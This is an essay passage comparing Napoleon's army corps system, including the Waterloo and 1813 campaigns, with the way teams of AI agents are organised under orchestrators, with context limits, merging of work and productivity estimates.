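In the November report, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its people, to keep the agents. If 60% of the people with agents are as productive as the whole team without them, the agents multiply labor by roughly 1.7. The answer about computing power implies a multiplier of roughly 1.4, if labor and computing power are weighted equally, as Cotra does. Both are far below the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. The companies and the questions differ, and researchers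 may have been reluctant to trade away colleagues even hypothetically, but a gap this large suggests that impressions of the speed-up are not very reliable.

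## Where the comparison with army corps holds and where it breaks

The clearest benefit of agent teams has been speed, and the corps also gave Napoleon speed at Ulm. This could be a coincidence, because two organizations can look the same on a diagram and work for different reasons. The history of the corps is a guide to agents only where the reasons are the same.

### Roads, tools and messages

The comparison holds best between separate roads and separate context windows. A road can carry only so many men in a day, the land beside it can feed only so many, and a window can hold only so many tokens. Splitting the army across roads, or the material across windows, gets around these limits. A team of agents should therefore help most when the material doesn't fit in one window, and much less when it does. Results in web research roughly fit this expectation. Kimi K2.5's team lost most of its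 lead over the single agent once that agent could clear its window.

The comparison breaks down when the parts come together. Durham sums up Napoleon's method as marching divided and fighting united. When a corps reached the battlefield, it brought all its men and guns, but a worker agent that has read 67,000 tokens of the merchant's letters sends back only 2,000 tokens. Agents that write programs or proofs are more like a corps, because everything they write can go into the shared version.

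Each corps had its own infantry, cavalry and artillery, and each worker has a full set of tools, for much the same reason. A unit that lacks something has to ask for it, which takes time and gives headquarters more to do. But cavalry was scarce, and a squadron assigned to one corps was not available to another. After his victory at Lützen in May 1813, Napoleon couldn't pursue the enemy properly because he had too few horsemen, and he needed many of those to guard his rear against raiders. Tools are easier to supply, since a developer can give the same search tool to a thousand workers, and its description takes up only a little space in each worker's context window.

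The day's-march rule has no real equivalent. It protected a corps from the enemy, whereas a limit on how long agents work before merging protects their work from clashing with changes their teammates make in the meantime. Suppose two agents each make 20 changes in a day. If they merge only in the evening, any of 20 × 20 = 400 pairs of changes might clash. If they also merge at noon and continue from the combined version, there are only 2 × 10 × 10 = 200 such pairs. The best interval depends on how often changes clash and how much work a merge takes. Agents proving separate lemmas in Lean can work apart indefinitely, provided nobody changes the statements.

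Marshal Berthier's staff worked somewhat like a shared database. According to Durham, all military correspondence went through Berthier, and even a marshal who reported directly to Napoleon had to give Berthier a copy. The staff filed a copy of every order and kept registers, situation reports and a war diary. Headquarters could look up where a corps should be and what its orders were, much as an agent looks up which tasks are taken. Agents don't depend on couriers, so they should coordinate far better than Napoleon's marshals if slow messages were the main difficulty of command.

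Kuehn (1998), in *Operational Art and the 1813 Campaign in Germany*, argues that the speed of a message matters less than whether subordinates understand what the commander wants and can carry it out. Kuehn disagrees with the military theorist James Schneider, who had suggested that a telegraph could have changed the result of Waterloo. At Chancellorsville, in the American Civil War, General Hooker had the telegraph and still couldn't coordinate with General Sedgwick, while the opposing commander, Lee, had subordinates who knew his intentions. Many teams of agents are in Hooker's position, because their messages arrive at once but the agents misread them or don't do what they have agreed.

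### A corps between two battles

On 16 June 1815, two days before Waterloo, the French fought two battles a few miles apart. Napoleon attacked the Prussians at Ligny, while Marshal Ney, with the left wing of the army, tried to take the crossroads at Quatre Bras from the Duke of Wellington. Ney was counting on I Corps, under General d'Erlon. At about a quarter past five he learned that it had marched towards Ligny without his knowledge. Wellington was receiving reinforcements faster than Ney, so Ney ordered d'Erlon to return at once. The corps fought in neither battle. *Battle of Quatre Bras* attributes this to contradictory orders from imperial headquarters.

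Napoleon won at Ligny, but the Prussians escaped north, and he sent Marshal Grouchy after them with part of the army. On 18 June three Prussian corps marched to Waterloo and attacked the French right flank. Grouchy never got there. The rule about marching towards the sound of guns didn't settle what he should do, because he had orders to pursue the Prussians. Kuehn doubts that a telegraph would have helped, because Grouchy was too far away and a Prussian force under General Thielmann stood between him and the battle.

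D'Erlon had two superiors who could each move his corps without the other knowing. A worker agent that takes instructions from two orchestrators could easily repeat his march, abandoning one job for another and finishing neither. Cursor's workers each report to one planner, which should prevent this. The risk returns in newer systems where any agent can message any other. A database can reduce it if agents must check a worker's current assignment before giving it a new one.

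Grouchy's failure is harder to prevent, because he was following an order that no longer fit the situation. A worker that sees only its own assignment can't tell when the rest of the project has made that assignment pointless, so someone else has to notice and change it. But unlike a corps, a worker has no distance to cover. It can start a new assignment as soon as it gets one, and the team loses only the work already done on the old one.

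### Davout at Auerstedt

Nine years earlier, the French had won despite a similar accident. On 14 October 1806 Napoleon attacked the Prussians at Jena, believing he faced their main army. The main army was to the north, near Auerstedt, where it met Marshal Davout's III Corps. Davout had about 27,000 men and the Prussians roughly twice as many. By the day's-march rule he only had to hold out until help came, but he won without any. Marshal Bernadotte's corps was between the two battlefields and, like d'Erlon's, fought on neither. The Prussian army collapsed within weeks, and 51 of its 60 infantry regiments disappeared.

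The corps system made the victory at Auerstedt possible, because Davout had infantry, cavalry, guns and the authority to use them. But the other marshals had these too, so much of the credit must go to Davout and his troops. In several of the experiments with agents, the workers' ability mattered less than the orchestrator's. One likely reason is that an orchestrator can reject a worker's report and ask for another, whereas Napoleon couldn't have the battle fought again.

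### Attacking the marshals

By 1813 the Allies had noticed how much depended on who was in command. Napoleon had lost most of his army in Russia the year before, and Prussia had joined the Russians against him. He raised another army, drove them back more than 200 miles in a month and beat them in two major battles (Leggiere 2015, *Trachenberg and Reichenbach*). During the truce that followed, the Allies met at Trachenberg, a castle in Silesia, and agreed to fight with three separate armies. Austria joined them in August.

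The plan was for each army to avoid battle with Napoleon himself, threaten his communications and attack his marshals, according to *Trachenberg Plan, 12 July 1813*. Kuehn points out that the written agreement contained no order to retreat from Napoleon. Armies he was not attacking were to advance against his flank and rear. General Moreau, who had experimented with corps before Napoleon did and was now advising the Russian tsar, warned, "Expect a defeat whenever the Emperor attacks in person." His prediction mostly held over the next few weeks.

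| Date in 1813 | Battle | French commander | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 August | Grossbeeren | Oudinot | defeat; advance on Berlin stopped |
| 26 August | Katzbach | Macdonald | defeat; over 15,000 men lost |
| 26–27 August | Dresden | Napoleon | victory; about 38,000 Allied casualties to 10,000 French |
| 29–30 August | Kulm | Vandamme | defeat; over half his corps destroyed |
| 6 September | Dennewitz | Ney | defeat |

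At Grossbeeren, Oudinot was advancing through wet woodland in three columns, each about the size of a corps. The Prussians beat the middle one before the others could reach it. Macdonald crossed the river Katzbach despite strict orders not to. Marshal Marmont had warned Napoleon beforehand that on the day he won a great victory, he might learn that he had lost two battles.

Through September, Napoleon hurried from one front to another. Whichever army he approached would withdraw while another advanced elsewhere. Thousands of his young conscripts dropped out on these marches, and his supplies couldn't keep up. In October the three Allied armies, with a fourth from Poland, defeated him at Leipzig and drove him out of Germany.

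The French still had corps, but they had too few commanders who could direct several at once. Durham writes that Napoleon kept the same system of command while his army grew from 50,000 men to 400,000. He made the decisions himself, which became much harder when his forces were spread over several fronts. Several of his best independent commanders were elsewhere, including Davout, who was holding Hamburg.

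An orchestrator can also have more to direct than it can handle, but a developer can then add subplanners as capable as the orchestrator. This is probably the greatest advantage agents have over army corps, because Napoleon could not duplicate a commander as able as Davout.

### Copies without an enemy

Copies of a model share blind spots, so they tend to repeat one another's mistakes. Napoleon's commanders differed more from one another. Oudinot's columns were too far apart to help one another, Macdonald went where he had orders not to go, and Vandamme pursued a beaten army into a valley and found a Prussian corps behind him. Davout might well have avoided all three mistakes.

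The Prussians wanted their officers to think more alike. Their corps were spread among the three Allied armies, so General Gneisenau, who ran the Prussian general staff, chose chiefs of staff with the same professional training for the main corps. These chiefs could take complaints and doubts directly to him. Kuehn thinks this helped hold the campaign together while the army commanders quarrelled.

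Copies of a model have had identical training, yet pairs of them write programs that don't fit together. The Prussian officers had a common plan as well as their training, and Kuehn is struck by how short it was. It set out what each army should do if Napoleon attacked it, and what it should do if he attacked one of the others. Shared design documents do something similar for programming agents.

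The Allies looked for the weaker French commanders and attacked them, but most agents have no enemy. When agents try to prove a theorem, for example, no opponent is looking for the weakest of them. (Agents that search the web are a partial exception, since someone can write a page to mislead them.) A team with a good verifier can also throw away a poor worker's results and try again, while Napoleon couldn't undo Vandamme's defeat in 1813 and give his task to another general. Such a team can therefore get by with some poor workers.

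Developers can also try out a new organization much faster. The French army took about five years to get from permanent corps to a working system, while Cursor could compare its old and new systems after four hours. Developers can learn more about teams of agents from such a test than from any of Napoleon's campaigns. The history of the corps is mainly useful as a source of questions to test, such as whether a worker should ever take instructions from two orchestrators.

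### More men and more tokens

With both the corps and agent teams, it is hard to tell how much the new organization itself helped, because it came with more resources. Durham notes that Napoleon inherited large conscript armies from the Revolution. France made yearly conscription permanent in 1798, two years before he made the corps permanent. Agent teams usually use more tokens than a single agent.

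It may not even be possible to divide the credit between tokens and context windows. Suppose one road can carry and feed 50,000 men. If a general sends 150,000 men down it, the extra 100,000 are of little use. If he has only 50,000 men, two more roads don't help much either. But with 150,000 men and three roads, he can use them all. The gain comes from having both, so it makes little sense to divide it between the men and the roads. Tokens and context windows can work the same way. Extra tokens are of little use to an agent whose window is full, and a team without enough tokens to fill extra windows gains little from having them.

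An experimenter can test this by running one agent and a team, each on a small budget and on a large one. No historical comparison is as clean, but the 1813 campaign comes closest, because by then both sides had mass conscription and corps. By Kuehn's figures, the Allies had over 570,000 soldiers in central Europe that autumn and Napoleon had about 410,000. The Allies won the campaign. Napoleon had won at Lützen that spring, when he had the larger army, with 110,000 men against 73,000. With similar organization on both sides, numbers seem to have mattered a lot, though they didn't decide everything, since Napoleon beat the largest of the three Allied armies at Dresden.

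### How historians divide the credit

Messman (2020), in *The Austrian Army in the War of the Sixth Coalition*, also finds that warfare changed dramatically in these years with almost no new technology. Messman attributes the change to the citizen army combined with an early form of operational art, the skill of joining separate marches and battles into one campaign. Using corps was part of that skill, but on this view they would have achieved much less without the mass of new soldiers.

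Napoleon's own ability is another explanation for his success, and his first campaigns are the best evidence for it. Messman holds that his "unique talent" decided the war in Italy in 1796–97. Napoleon didn't make the corps permanent until three years later, so he evidently didn't need permanent corps to beat the Austrians. Durham, who gives organization more credit than most, suggests that Napoleon was already trying out parts of his later system in Italy. DiMichele doubts that genius is the right word and thinks Napoleon drew on those early victories for the rest of his career.

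Experienced soldiers also mattered to Napoleon's success, and by 1813 he had far fewer of them. Many of the men of 1805 had fought in Italy or Egypt, while two-thirds of the army of autumn 1813 were between 18 and 20 years old, and 90,000 were on the sick list before the fighting began. Durham adds that so many experienced commanders died that the whole organization became less effective. The army of 1813 had the same kind of corps as the army that took Ulm but got much worse results. This is strong evidence that corps alone were not enough, though the enemy had also improved.

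The historians whom Messman surveys disagree about which change mattered most. Loraine Petre thought Napoleon's judgment had been declining since 1809. F. N. Maude emphasized the nationalism of the Allied armies, which made them harder to break. Leggiere emphasizes both Prussian nationalism and Prussia's adoption of French methods. All of them may be right, but nobody can rerun 1813 with one cause changed to measure how much each contributed.

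### Why battles exaggerate small advantages

The victory at Ulm makes the new organization look like a sudden leap. But an army doesn't have to be much better than its enemy to win overwhelmingly. During the First World War the English engineer Frederick Lanchester described a simple model of this. Two forces of $A$ and $B$ equally good soldiers shoot at each other, and each side loses men at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still shooting:

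$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -kB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -kA$$

$A^2 - B^2$ therefore stays the same throughout the fight, because its rate of change is $-2kAB + 2kAB = 0$. If 11,000 men fight 10,000 to the end, a lead of 10%, the larger side still has $\sqrt{11{,}000^2 - 10{,}000^2}$, or about 4,600, when the smaller has nobody left. Real battles are much messier, and armies usually break long before the last man falls, but a broken army can lose even more men in the pursuit.

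Test scores usually rise more gradually than this. A team that is slightly better than one agent at each of a thousand separate questions gets slightly more of them right, like the teams that led by about three points in web research. A sudden gain is more likely when only a complete result counts. Suppose a project has 100 steps that must all succeed. If a better organization raises the success rate of each step from 97% to 99%, the chance of finishing the project rises from 5% to 37%.

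The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was an all-or-nothing task of this kind. The failed attempts produced some usable pieces, but only the team that used Prove2Me completed the proof. The agents' everyday work may have improved much less than the change from failure to success suggests.

In war, a sudden gain also depends on the enemy not having the same organization. Kuehn, following the historian Robert Epstein, thinks Austria had removed the basic French advantage by 1809, four years after Ulm. Russia officially introduced corps in 1810, and by 1813 Napoleon's main opponents all had them. After 1809, one battle, or even one campaign, rarely destroyed a whole field army. French corps could still march and feed themselves separately, but now enemy corps could too.

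By contrast, a better way to organize agents stays useful when others adopt it. If a rival copies Cursor's system, the database program Cursor's agents wrote still passes its tests. Cursor would lose only its lead. It would probably lose that much sooner than Napoleon lost his, because software companies often publish their designs and a competitor can try one out in an afternoon.
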